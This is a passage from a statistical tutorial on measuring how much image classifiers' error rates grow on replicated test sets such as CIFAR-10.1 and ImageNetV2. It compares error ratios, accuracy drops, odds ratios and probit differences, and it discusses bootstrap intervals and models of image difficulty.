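The two impossible entries are impossible because of the original test set. Shake-Shake made only about 290 mistakes on it, so the upper end of the interval is at least 12% above the ratio, however many new images anyone collects.

MNIST is an extreme case, because the new test set is five times as large as the old one. The most accurate model that Yadav and Bottou tested had an error of 0.24% on the standard 10,000 digits and 0.32% on the 50,000 recovered ones. The ratio is 1.33, but the model made only 24 mistakes on the standard digits, so the interval is wide, from 0.87 to 2.05. For LeNet-5, which made 82 mistakes on them, the interval is 1.05 to 1.66. Every model they list did slightly worse on the recovered digits, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models were tested on the same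 10,000 standard digits. If those happened to be a little easy, every ratio would be too high.

The formula also treats each image as an independent draw, which isn't quite right for MNIST because each person wrote many digits. Yadav and Bottou found that 48 Census Bureau employees wrote nearly half of the standard test digits. They add that these digits are very clean and contribute little to the error. Still, if a classifier repeatedly misreads one student's odd sevens, those mistakes carry less information than the same number from different writers, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives.

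### Comparing two ratios

DARC's error ratio is 3.1 and Shake-Shake's is 2.4. Their intervals overlap between 2.6 and 2.9, but that does not mean the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some pictures are hard for nearly every network and others are easy for nearly every network. Recht and colleagues note that the convolutional networks they tested shared many errors on CIFAR-10. If the new test set happens to contain a few extra hard pictures, both ratios rise together, and the difference between them changes less than either one does. For any two measurements $X$ and $Y$,

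$$\text{Var}(X-Y)=\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Y)-2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y),$$

where the covariance $\text{Cov}(X,Y)$ is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. Leaving it out makes the difference look more uncertain than it is.

Ignoring the correlation between the two ratios could change the conclusion here. DARC's ratio is 1.28 times Shake-Shake's. If we treat the two ratios as independent, the 95% interval for this factor is 0.99 to 1.65, which just includes 1. If the logs of the ratios had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be 1.07 to 1.53, which excludes 1. We need the saved answers to calculate the correlation, because the published error rates aren't enough.

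The usual tool is the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of a new test set by resampling the images we already have. To compare models A and B:

1. Draw 10,000 images at random from the 10,000 original ones, putting each back before the next draw. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 2,021 images from the new test set in the same way.
3. Compute both models' error rates on these resampled sets, using the same draws for A and B, and from them the two ratios $r_A$ and $r_B$.
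4. Record $\ln r_A - \ln r_B$.
5. Repeat all this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded values form the interval, and if it excludes zero, the ratios differ by more than chance would easily explain.

Using the same draws for both models preserves the correlation. Separate draws would give the over-wide interval again. Researchers in other fields also use shared draws. For example, *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) applies the same resampled indices to both classifiers it compares. Yadav and Bottou also use this kind of pairing to test which of two models makes fewer mistakes. On MNIST, resampling whole writers instead of single digits would account for the dependence between one person's digits.

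The bootstrap is less reliable with little data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of language models with between 3 and 100 questions and found that bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should. Image test sets are far larger, but an error ratio depends on the number of mistakes, which can still be small. If a model made only three mistakes on the original set, about 5% of the resamples would contain none of them, and the ratio in those resamples would be infinite.

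### Drop, ratio, odds ratio and probit difference

Besides the accuracy drop and the error ratio, one can report an odds ratio or a difference on the probit scale.

| Measure | AlexNet | DARC | Shake-Shake with Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop (points) | 13.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Error ratio | 1.73 | 3.09 | 2.41 |
| Odds ratio | 2.06 | 3.33 | 2.52 |
| Probit difference | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

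AlexNet's accuracy drops 13 points on the new test set and Shake-Shake's drops only 4, but Shake-Shake has the higher error ratio, 2.4 compared with 1.7. The drop in accuracy is the same for both models when measured on the probit scale.

The accuracy drop matters most to someone who has to fix the mistakes. The error ratio is the factor by which the old score understated the number of mistakes, so it suits a reader who sees "2.9% error" in a paper and wants to know how wrong that figure would be on new images. Its weakness is that its maximum differs between models. No error rate can exceed 100%, so AlexNet's ratio could never be higher than 5.6, while Shake-Shake's could reach 34. A weak model may have a low ratio partly because it had less room to get worse.

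The odds of an error are the number of wrong answers per right answer, $e/(1-e)$, and the odds ratio divides the new odds by the old:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{e_2/(1-e_2)}{e_1/(1-e_1)}.$$

The odds ratio has no upper limit, and it leads to the same conclusion whether it is computed from correct answers or errors. When errors are rare, it nearly equals the error ratio, as it does for Shake-Shake. It is most useful for comparing models with very different error rates, but few people have an intuition for what doubling the odds means.

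Counting right answers instead of errors can reverse a comparison between models. AlexNet lost 16% of its right answers and Shake-Shake only 4%, so AlexNet did worse by the ratio of accuracies, although Shake-Shake has the higher error ratio. Shannin and Brumback (2022) describe the same problem in medicine in *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*. In mid-2020, 7.5% of Mexicans in their forties with a COVID-19 diagnosis had died, against 0.9% of Italians of that age, a ratio of 8.3. For people in their sixties the rates were 25.3% and 10.6%, a ratio of 2.4. But the difference in death rates was more than twice as large for the older group, and the ratio of survival rates also showed a wider gap between the countries for that group. Shannin and Brumback prove that if the ratios for both outcomes agree on which group fared worse, the difference and the odds ratio agree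 too. This settles the comparison of DARC with Shake-Shake, since DARC has the higher error ratio and also lost the larger share of its right answers. It can't settle the comparison of AlexNet with Shake-Shake, because the two ratios disagree.

The probit difference is the original accuracy minus the new one after converting both to the probit scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(1-e_1) - \Phi^{-1}(1-e_2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. On this scale an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so a point of accuracy counts for more near the top. Recht and colleagues found that the probit scale described their ImageNet results better than plain accuracies did, over a range from 21% to 83%. They also offer a simple model in which it would be the natural choice. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance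 $\sigma^2$, and each classifier has a skill $s$. The classifier gets an image of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, a classifier's skill cancels out of the probit difference, so the difference is the same for every classifier. The probit difference is therefore the measure to use for how much harder the new images are, regardless of how good the classifier is. This interpretation depends on the model of difficulty, which its inventors offer only as an illustration.

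A paper that reports one of these measures should also give both error rates, as Shannin and Brumback urge for medical risks. Readers can then calculate the other measures.

### Rounding, top-5 scores, averages and wrong labels

Rounding affects a ratio more than a drop in accuracy because a small denominator magnifies it. One Shake-Shake network in the 2018 table has printed errors of 3.0% and 8.6%, which give a ratio of 2.9. The table gives 2.8, presumably because Recht and colleagues divided before rounding. The problem is worse on MNIST, where rounding the best model's errors from 0.24% and 0.32% to 0.2% and 0.3% would raise the ratio from 1.33 to 1.5. Working from counts of mistakes avoids the problem.

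Top-1 and top-5 error ratios aren't comparable, so a comparison between benchmarks has to use the same kind of score for both. The network that led on the original ImageNet images has a top-1 error of 17.1% on them and 27.8% on ImageNetV2, a ratio of 1.6. Its top-5 error rises from 3.8% to 9.9%, a ratio of 2.6. The network looks much less reliable by the top-5 ratio, although its top-5 accuracy fell by only 6.1 points, compared with 10.7 for top-1.

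Ratios can be averaged in several ways. For the three CIFAR-10 models in the tables above, the ordinary mean of the ratios is 2.4. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 2.3. Dividing the mean new error by the mean original error gives 2.0, because AlexNet makes most of the mistakes and so has the most influence on both means. Averaging logarithms is usually the best way to describe a typical model, since a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 1/2 then average to 1 instead of 1.25. According to Cochrane, an organisation that compiles reviews of medical trials, reviewers usually take logarithms of ratios too. Adding models doesn't make any of these averages much more certain, because all the models are tested on the same images.

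Wrong labels distort the error ratio most when a model is nearly perfect. Suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong in both test sets, and that a model's true error rates are 1% on the original images and 3% on the new ones. Its measured error rates will be about 2% and 4%, so the ratio falls from 3 to 2, while the drop in accuracy is still 2 points. If 1% of the original labels and 2% of the new ones are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake will get a ratio of 2. Before drawing conclusions from the ratio of a very accurate model, someone should check the labels of the images it got wrong in both test sets, ideally without knowing which set each image came from. Correcting only the new labels would artificially lower the ratio.

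## Testing whether the ratio is the same for every model

An appendix to the 2018 CIFAR-10 study lists the error ratios of all 30 models that Recht and colleagues tested. The ratios range from 1.7 to 3.1. The table below gives 16 of them, in order of original error.

| Model | Original error | New error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 2.9% | 7.0% | 2.4 |
| Shake-Shake, 96 channels | 2.9% | 8.1% | 2.8 |
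| ShakeDrop | 3.1% | 7.7% | 2.5 |
| DARC | 3.4% | 10.5% | 3.1 |
| ResNeXt | 3.6% | 10.4% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 4.1% | 10.3% | 2.5 |
| DenseNet | 4.5% | 12.4% | 2.8 |
| Neural architecture search | 4.6% | 11.2% | 2.4 |
| ResNet, 164 layers | 5.8% | 14.1% | 2.4 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.3 |
| VGG, 15 layers | 7.0% | 15.1% | 2.2 |
| ResNet, 32 layers | 7.5% | 15.1% | 2.0 |
| AlexNet with data augmentation | 11.5% | 22.5% | 2.0 |
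| Random features, best version | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 |
| Random features, worst version | 16.7% | 32.1% | 1.9 |
| AlexNet without augmentation | 18.0% | 31.1% | 1.7 |

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the pictures, such as mirror images. Random features are an older method that uses small patches sampled from images as the network's filters instead of learning them.

Across the whole table, better models have higher ratios, and the ratio is roughly constant only within a narrow band of accuracy. Nine ResNet and VGG networks with original errors between 5.8% and 7.5% all have ratios between 2.0 and 2.4. The four random-features models all have a ratio of 1.9, while the ten best networks, with original errors of 3.8% or less, have ratios from 2.4 to 3.1. If every model had the typical ratio of 2.3, AlexNet without augmentation would have a new error of about 41%, 10 points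 more than its actual new error.

A trend visible in a table could come from a few odd models or from chance, so it needs a test. Three simple tests can use published error rates.

### Converting the published line into errors

Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new accuracy against its original accuracy and found that the points lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_\text{new} = 1.62\,\text{acc}_\text{orig} - 65.5\%.$$

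Replacing each accuracy with one minus the error gives a line for the errors:

$$e_\text{new} = 1 - 1.62\,(1-e_\text{orig}) + 0.655 = 3.5\% + 1.62\,e_\text{orig}.$$

Dividing by the original error then gives the ratio:

$$\frac{e_\text{new}}{e_\text{orig}} = 1.62 + \frac{3.5\%}{e_\text{orig}}.$$

The ratio would be the same for every model only if the offset were zero, but here it is 3.5%. With this offset, the ratio is 1.8 at an original error of 18%, 2.1 at 7% and 2.8 at 3%. These ratios are close to the values in the table.

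The accuracy drop is the new error minus the original error, or $3.5\% + 0.62\,e_\text{orig}$. Better models therefore lose fewer points of accuracy, but their errors grow by a larger factor. Recht and colleagues gave two descriptions of the pattern, and both fit this line. In 2018, they noted that the relative increase in error tends to be larger for better models, and in 2019, they described the pattern as robustness that improves with accuracy.

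The two measures can even give conflicting results for a single change to a network. Adding Cutout to the Wide ResNet lowered its original error from 4.1% to 3.0% and its new error from 10.3% to 8.0%. The new error fell by about twice as many points as the original error, yet the ratio rose from 2.5 to 2.6.

Rounding the slope can make the converted offset misleading. The conversion multiplies the slope by an accuracy near 100%, so a slope that is off by 0.005 moves the offset by half a point. Fitting a line directly to the 30 pairs of errors gives an offset of 3.8%, not 3.5%.

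A direct fit puts the offset of the error line between 3.3% and 4.4% with 95% confidence, which rules out zero, the value a constant ratio would require. The published uncertainty of the -65.5% term, 3.2 points either way, does not apply to this offset. It describes the accuracy line at an original accuracy of 0%, far from any of the models, while the offset of the error line is its value at 100%, close to the best networks. Using the published uncertainty for the error line would give an offset of 3.5% give or take 3.2, and a constant ratio would wrongly seem almost possible.

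### Fitting a slope on logarithmic scales

The offset test assumes a straight line. A test that suits ratios better takes logarithms of both errors and fits

$$\ln e_\text{new} = a + b\,\ln e_\text{orig}.$$

If every model has the same ratio $r$, then $\ln e_\text{new} = \ln r + \ln e_\text{orig}$, so the slope $b$ is 1. A slope below 1 means better models have higher ratios.

For all 30 rows of the 2018 table, the slope is 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.80. With errors in percent, the fitted curve is roughly

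$$e_\text{new} = 3.6\,e_\text{orig}^{\,0.75}, \qquad \text{ratio} = 3.6\,e_\text{orig}^{\,-0.25}.$$

Halving the original error therefore raises the ratio by about a fifth.

This result does not depend on the old methods at the bottom of the table, which differ greatly from modern networks. Without the six weakest models, the slope is 0.71, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.80.

Noise in the original errors can also bias the slope. If chance makes a model's original error too low, its ratio will be too high. This creates a link between low error and high ratio even where none exists, and pulls the slope below 1. The bias grows with the noise relative to the real differences between models. On CIFAR-10 it is under 1%, because the original errors differ by a factor of six, while chance typically moves even the smallest of them by only about 6%. It would matter much more for a dozen models with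 nearly equal scores.

The interval for the slope also assumes that the 30 models are independent, but they were all tested on the same images. If the new test set happened to contain too many images that are hard only for the best networks, the ratios of all those networks would be inflated. Comparing only two models avoids counting the same accident many times. The ratio of Shake-Shake with Cutout is 1.40 times that of AlexNet. Even ignoring the correlation between them, the 95% interval for this factor runs from 1.13 to 1.72, so these two models are enough to reject a constant ratio. An analyst with the saved predictions can get a better interval for the slope by resampling the images, as for a comparison of two ratios, and refitting the slope for each resample.

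The MNIST results are too uncertain to show whether the ratio is constant. LeNet-5 and the best model tested on MNIST both have ratios of about 1.3, and the slope between the two points is 0.99, close to the value of 1 that a constant ratio would give. But the best model made only 24 mistakes on the original digits, so the interval for the slope is wide. It runs from about 0.6 to 1.4, which includes both 1 and the CIFAR-10 value.

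### A line or a curve

The straight line and the logarithmic curve agree that the ratio isn't constant, but they disagree about how fast it rises for very good models. A third candidate is a straight line on the probit scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_\text{new}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_\text{orig}) + v.$$

If $u$ is 1, every model loses the same amount on the probit scale. For the 30 CIFAR-10 models, the best fit has $u = 0.95$ and $v = -0.40$, and the 95% interval for $u$ runs from 0.90 to 1.00. The data are therefore barely compatible with a constant probit difference and incompatible with a constant error ratio.

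Within the range of the 2018 models, a line and a probit curve predict the new error about equally well, each typically missing by about 0.8 points. Comparing them further requires models outside that range. A year later, Recht and colleagues added five networks with lower original errors than any model in the 2018 table. All five were trained with AutoAugment, a method that searches for the most useful ways to distort the training pictures. The next table compares their actual ratios with forecasts from fits to the 2018 models only.

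| AutoAugment network | Original error | New error | Actual ratio | Straight line | Probit curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Shake-Shake, 112 channels | 1.9% | 6.1% | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Shake-Shake, 96 channels | 2.0% | 6.3% | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Wide ResNet | 2.5% | 7.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Shake-Shake, 32 channels | 2.7% | 7.1% | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

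The straight line is too high for all five networks. The probit curve is too high for three and too low for two, but never by more than about 0.3. The logarithmic curve fits about as well.

The straight line still overestimates the PyramidNet's error ratio when the fit includes the new models. The line that Recht and colleagues published in 2019 has a slope of 1.69 and an offset of -72.7% for accuracy, which becomes 3.7% for error. At an original error of 1.6%, it gives a new error of 6.4% and a ratio of 4.0. Fitting the rounded errors directly lowers the ratio to 3.7, again because of rounding in the slope. Both ratios are above the interval for the PyramidNet's actual ratio of 2.8, which ends at about 3.6.

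The ratio rises as models improve because the straight line relating error on the two test sets has an offset. A model on that line with no errors on the original test set would still get 3% or 4% of the new images wrong, so its ratio would be infinite. The line is a good summary of models between 82% and 97% accuracy, but it shouldn't be used to predict how a more accurate model would do.

It's less clear whether the ratio is still rising among the most accurate networks. The highest ratios, 3.1 and 3.2, belong to networks with original errors between 1.9% and 3.4%, and the most accurate network has a lower ratio. But each of these ratios is uncertain by a fifth or more, so it would be hard to tell a slow rise from a levelling off.

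### The same tests on ImageNet

ImageNet models make far more mistakes, and their ratios are lower. The following table uses top-1 errors from the 2019 study by Recht and colleagues. The last column is the probit difference.

| Model | Original error | New error | Ratio | Probit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.63 | 0.36 |
| SENet-154 | 18.7% | 29.5% | 1.58 | 0.35 |
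| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 33.0% | 1.52 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 36.7% | 1.54 | 0.37 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8% | 38.1% | 1.48 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 42.8% | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 41.8% | 54.7% | 1.31 | 0.33 |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| Fisher vectors, best version | 64.9% | 75.9% | 1.17 | 0.32 |
| Fisher vectors, worst version | 78.8% | 85.0% | 1.08 | 0.24 |

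As on CIFAR-10, a narrow band looks constant. Leaving out AlexNet and the two SqueezeNets, the other 61 neural networks all have ratios between 1.4 and 1.6. The published line for ImageNet is

$$\text{acc}_\text{new} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_\text{orig} - 20.2\%,$$

which in errors becomes

$$e_\text{new} = 9.2\% + 1.11\,e_\text{orig}, \qquad \text{ratio} = 1.11 + \frac{9.2\%}{e_\text{orig}}.$$

Here the offset matters more than on CIFAR-10. Because the slope is close to 1, nearly every neural network loses between 10 and 14 points of accuracy, whatever its original score. A similar loss is a larger proportion of a small error than of a large one, so the ratio rises from AlexNet to PNASNet. The logarithmic slope for the 64 neural networks is about 0.78, close to the CIFAR-10 value and well below 1.

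The straight line fails for the Fisher vector models, which are at the low end of the accuracy scale and were left out of the published fit. The worst of them has an original accuracy of 21.2%. The line predicts a new accuracy of 3.3% for it, but the true figure is 15.0%. For models with original accuracy below about 18%, the line would predict negative accuracies.

A probit line fits the whole range of models. Fitted to all 67, it has slope $u = 0.95$ (interval 0.94 to 0.96) and intercept $v = -0.32$. It predicts a new accuracy of 14.1% for the worst Fisher vectors model and 72.2% for PNASNet, which matches PNASNet's actual new accuracy. This agrees with what Recht and colleagues found when they plotted the results on both scales. The slope is the same on CIFAR-10, but with only two benchmarks this could be a coincidence. Since $u$ is slightly below 1, better models lose a little more than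 weaker ones even on the probit scale.

Some of the trend in the ImageNet ratios depends on how the test set and the score are defined. On the easier Threshold0.7 version of ImageNetV2, PNASNet has a ratio of 1.16 and AlexNet has 1.12. All 64 neural networks lie between 1.08 and 1.17, with no obvious trend. Ratios can hardly vary much when the new images are only slightly harder than the old ones, so similar ratios on such a set are weak evidence that ratios would be similar on a harder one.

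The gap between PNASNet's ratio and AlexNet's is much wider for top-5 error (2.6 versus 1.6) than for top-1, because the best networks make very few top-5 errors on the original images. Anyone who reports that the ratio is "about the same" for two models should therefore state which score they used and how far apart the models' original errors were.

Correcting for the mismatch in selection frequency lowers the ratios but doesn't make them equal. The corrected accuracy drop is roughly the same for all models, about 3.6 points, so the ratio is 1.2 for a model with an original error of 17% and 1.1 for a model with an original error of 43%.

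### Newer models

The strongest model in the 2019 ImageNet study was 82.9% accurate on the original images. The first model in Hugging Face's *timm Top-20 ImageNet-1k Models*, a version of EVA-02 Large, is 90.05% accurate. timm is a library of pretrained image models, and its maintainers test them on both the original ImageNet set and ImageNetV2. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the guide to these scores, explains that the ImageNetV2 results list how each model's rank, top-1 accuracy, and top-5 accuracy differ from those on the original set. Hugging Face's *timm documentation* records an update to the results files on October 31, 2025, which added some new models and checked the scores under several software versions.

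The tables list differences in accuracy, not ratios, but the conversion is short. If a model has an original accuracy of $a$ percent and loses $d$ points, then

$$\text{error ratio} = 1 + \frac{d}{100-a}.$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 85% to 75% has a ratio of 1 + 10/15, or 1.67. One that falls from 90% to 80% has a ratio of 2, although it loses the same ten points.

EVA-02 Large would be a good test of the three descriptions, because its original error of 9.9% is far below PNASNet's 17.1%. If the ratio stayed at PNASNet's 1.63, EVA-02 Large's error on ImageNetV2 would be about 16%. The probit fit predicts 18%, a ratio of 1.8, and the straight line predicts 20%, a ratio of 2.0. With 10,000 images, an error near 18% is uncertain by less than one percentage point, so a single run can distinguish these predictions.

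But a miss could have more than one explanation. The fits come from models from 2018 and earlier, whereas *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) describes EVA-02 as pretrained on large multimodal datasets and then fine-tuned on a larger version of ImageNet. The extra training images might help more on one test set than on the other.

The original scores are also harder to interpret at this level. The guide to the timm results warns that the ImageNet validation images aren't a true test set, because developers use them to select models during training. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's labels have some kind of problem, which is twice EVA-02's entire error rate. Many of the mistakes in the denominator of its ratio may therefore be disagreements over the correct label.

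*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) shows that the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 depends on which labels count as correct. It compares 315 neural networks on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. With one correct label per picture, all of them are less accurate on ImageNetV2, by roughly 6 to 14 percentage points. When any valid label counts as correct for pictures that show several things, the losses range from 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lose less than one point.

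A constant ratio doesn't fit these more lenient scores either. If every network's error grew by the same factor, the points each network lost would be proportional to its original error. A network that lost 11 points would then need more than eleven times the original error of any network that lost less than one point. By the ordinary top-1 score, AlexNet's error is only about four times EVA-02's.

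Newer studies often report the correlation between accuracy on the two sets. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), which covers models that learn mainly from unlabelled pictures, finds a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, with only minor differences in rank. A high correlation doesn't show whether the ratio is constant, because points on any rising straight line have a correlation of 1 whatever the offset, and the offset makes the ratio vary.

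Other papers report only accuracy on the new test set. *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026) uses ImageNetV2 to check a family of models called EVT for overfitting, and notes that EVT-B beats BiFormer-B, a model of similar size, by 1.7 points on it. That lead is useful for choosing between the two models, but it doesn't show which model's original score was more inflated. To judge that, a reader needs both models' errors on both test sets, and has to allow for the higher ratio expected of the better model.

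## What a constant error ratio would mean

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, better classifiers have higher error ratios, and the ratio is roughly constant only among classifiers of similar accuracy. A constant ratio is still useful to examine because the simplest explanation of the added error predicts one. Seeing where that explanation fails also helps us judge whether a rising ratio counts against the better classifiers.

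### Easy and hard images

Recht and colleagues proposed the explanation in 2018. Suppose that every image is either easy or hard, and that every classifier errs $\kappa$ times as often on hard images as on easy ones. A classifier that mislabels a share $e$ of the easy images then mislabels a share $\kappa e$ of the hard ones. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of easy and hard images in the original test set, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the shares in the new one. The two error rates are

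$$e_\text{orig} = (p_1+\kappa p_2)\,e, \qquad e_\text{new} = (q_1+\kappa q_2)\,e.$$

Only $e$ differs from one classifier to another, and it cancels when we divide:

$$\frac{e_\text{new}}{e_\text{orig}} = \frac{q_1+\kappa q_2}{p_1+\kappa p_2}.$$

Suppose $\kappa$ is 5 and the share of hard images rises from 10% to 45%. The top of the fraction is 0.55 + 2.25 = 2.8 and the bottom is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, so the ratio is 2. A classifier that mislabels 5% of easy images and 25% of hard ones has an error of 7% on the original set and 14% on the new one. The error of a better classifier, which mislabels 2% of easy images and 10% of hard ones, goes from 2.8% to 5.6%.

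Recht and colleagues wrote their derivation in terms of accuracy, and its last line leaves out a constant. As printed, the new accuracy equals the original accuracy multiplied by the ratio, so a classifier with 93% accuracy and a ratio of 2 would score 186%. The full formula, with $r$ for the ratio, is

$$\text{acc}_\text{new} = r\,\text{acc}_\text{orig} + (1-r),$$

which gives 86%. The proportionality holds for errors and not for accuracies. The constant also ties the line down, since it must pass through 100% on both test sets. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their CIFAR-10 results misses that point by 3.5 percentage points.

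The ratio can't exceed $\kappa$, which it would reach only if the original images were all easy and the new ones all hard. It also can't exceed $q_2/p_2$, which is 4.5 in the example. Within those limits, many mixtures give the same ratio. If 10% of the original images are hard, a ratio of 2 could mean that 70% of the new ones are hard with $\kappa = 3$, or 31% with $\kappa = 10$. So a doubled error rate doesn't mean that the new set has twice as many hard images.

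The assumption that $\kappa$ is the same for every classifier can't hold over a wide range of accuracy. With the numbers in the example, AlexNet would have to mislabel 155% of the hard images to have its original ImageNet error of 43.5%.

The mixture can reproduce the rising ratios if $\kappa$ is higher for better networks, meaning that they have improved faster on easy images than on hard ones. With the same 10% and 45% of hard images, a $\kappa$ of 3.5 gives a ratio of 1.7, which matches AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and a $\kappa$ of 12 gives 2.8, which matches the best network in the 2019 study, a PyramidNet. But choosing a separate $\kappa$ for each classifier only describes the results without explaining them. Recht and colleagues called the mixture an illustration and did not claim that it was the true explanation.

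### What would follow from a constant ratio

If every classifier had the same error ratio, halving the error on the original test set would also halve it on the new one. A gain in percentage points would be multiplied by the ratio, so with a ratio of 2, a reduction in error from 7% to 5% on the original set would correspond to a reduction from 14% to 10% on the new one. The ranking would stay the same, and so would every comparison of the form "A makes 40% as many mistakes as B". A classifier that made no mistakes on the original set would also make none on the new one.

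A constant error ratio could explain one of the more encouraging results on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues point out that the lead of the best network, a Shake-Shake network with Cutout, over a standard 110-layer ResNet grew from about 4 points on the original test set to about 8 on the new one. If both networks' error rates doubled, the lead would double too, without any change in their relative standing. The ResNet made 2.2 times as many mistakes as the Shake-Shake network on the original images and 2.1 times as many on the new ones, so the Shake-Shake network's proportional lead shrank slightly.

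For the same reason, a slope above 1 in a plot of accuracies isn't additional good news. If the error ratio is constant, the slope equals that ratio, so it is above 1 whenever the new test set raises error.

A constant ratio above 1 also wouldn't show that anything is wrong with the new images. In the mixture, they are valid pictures, but more of them happen to be hard for classifiers. In 2019, Recht and colleagues checked whether people found them harder too. They took the roughly 5% of images that the fewest classifiers got right, 500 from the original test set and 115 from the new one, and asked nine graduate students to label them in random order. Five students did better on the new images and four on the original ones, and average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher on the new images. The experiment is small and compares only the hardest images of each set, so it doesn't show whether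 the new set has more images that people find hard. It does make it unlikely that the new set's hardest images are mostly junk.

Classifiers can keep improving while the ratio stays constant. If the ratio is 2 and error on the original test set falls from 18% to 3%, error on the new test set falls from 36% to 6%, a sixfold reduction on both.

A constant ratio wouldn't rule out adaptive overfitting either. Suppose years of tuning had halved every classifier's error on the original test set without reducing its error on new images. Every classifier would then have a ratio of 2 on a perfectly matched new set, exactly as if the new images were harder. If tuning had instead taken the same number of percentage points off every classifier's original error, the ratio would rise as original error fell. With 5 points, a classifier with an original error of 18% would have a new error of 23%, a ratio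 of 1.3, and one with an original error of 3% would have a new error of 8%, a ratio of 2.7.

Recht and colleagues argue against the more usual kind of overfitting, in which the most heavily tuned classifiers gain the most on the old test set but show diminishing returns on the new one. That would make the slope of new accuracy against old accuracy less than 1, and they found slopes above 1. On ImageNet, however, the slope falls to about 1 when Engstrom and colleagues correct for noisy selection frequencies. A slope of 1 still doesn't indicate diminishing returns, but it would also result if every classifier lost the same number of percentage points.

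### Difficulty as a continuous scale

A year after the mixture model, Recht and colleagues proposed the model behind the probit difference, in which difficulty varies continuously. An image's difficulty $\tau$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a classifier with skill $s$ gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$.

To find the accuracy on a whole test set, let $Z$ be a standard normal random number. $\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the probability that $Z$ is below $s-\tau$, or in other words that $\tau+Z$ is below $s$. Since $\tau$ and $Z$ are independent and normal, their sum is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$. On the probit scale, the classifier's accuracy is therefore

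$$z = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}.$$

Write this once for the original set, with $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$, and once for the new set, with $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$. Solving the first equation for $s$ and substituting into the second gives a straight line:

$$z_\text{new} = u\,z_\text{orig} + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

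The slope $u$ depends only on how varied the images are in each set, and $v$ is negative when the new images are harder on average. When $u = 1$, every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. The fitted CIFAR-10 slope of 0.95 would mean that the new images are slightly more varied. For example, if $\sigma_1$ were 1, $\sigma_2$ would be about 1.1.

Even with $u$ fixed at 1, the single value $v = -0.43$ reproduces most of the CIFAR-10 pattern. A classifier with an original error of 18% has a probit accuracy of 0.92. Adding $v$ lowers this to 0.49, which corresponds to a new error of 31.4% and a ratio of 1.7. The same calculation gives a ratio of 2.1 at an original error of 7%, 2.4 at 3% and 2.7 at 1.6%.

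In this calculation, each classifier has the same skill on both test sets, and the images get harder by the same amount for all of them. The ratio is higher for better classifiers because of the shape of the normal curve, not because they are more fragile. A classifier's error rate is the area under the distribution of $\tau+Z$ to the right of its skill. Making the images harder moves the curve to the right, which adds to that area. This adds 13 percentage points to AlexNet's original error rate of 18%, and 2.7 points to the PyramidNet's original 1.6%.

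Unlike the mixture, the normal curve also gives a reason for $\kappa$ to rise. A classifier with skill 1 mislabels 16% of images of difficulty 0 and 50% of images of difficulty 1, about 3 times the rate. For a classifier with skill 2, the figures are 2.3% and 16%, about 7 times the rate.

### How far to trust the normal curve

The straight line on the probit scale has continued to fit well. *Accuracy on the Line* tested 1,060 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, and the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in their CIFAR-10.1 accuracies on that scale. The classifiers included old methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training image.

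A good fit doesn't prove that difficulty is normally distributed, because other assumptions lead to nearly the same line. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, assume only that better classifiers get right most of what weaker ones get right, and that how often particular combinations of classifiers succeed doesn't change too much on the new test set. They show that the accuracies must then lie close to a line, and that their bounds can closely follow the probit curve.

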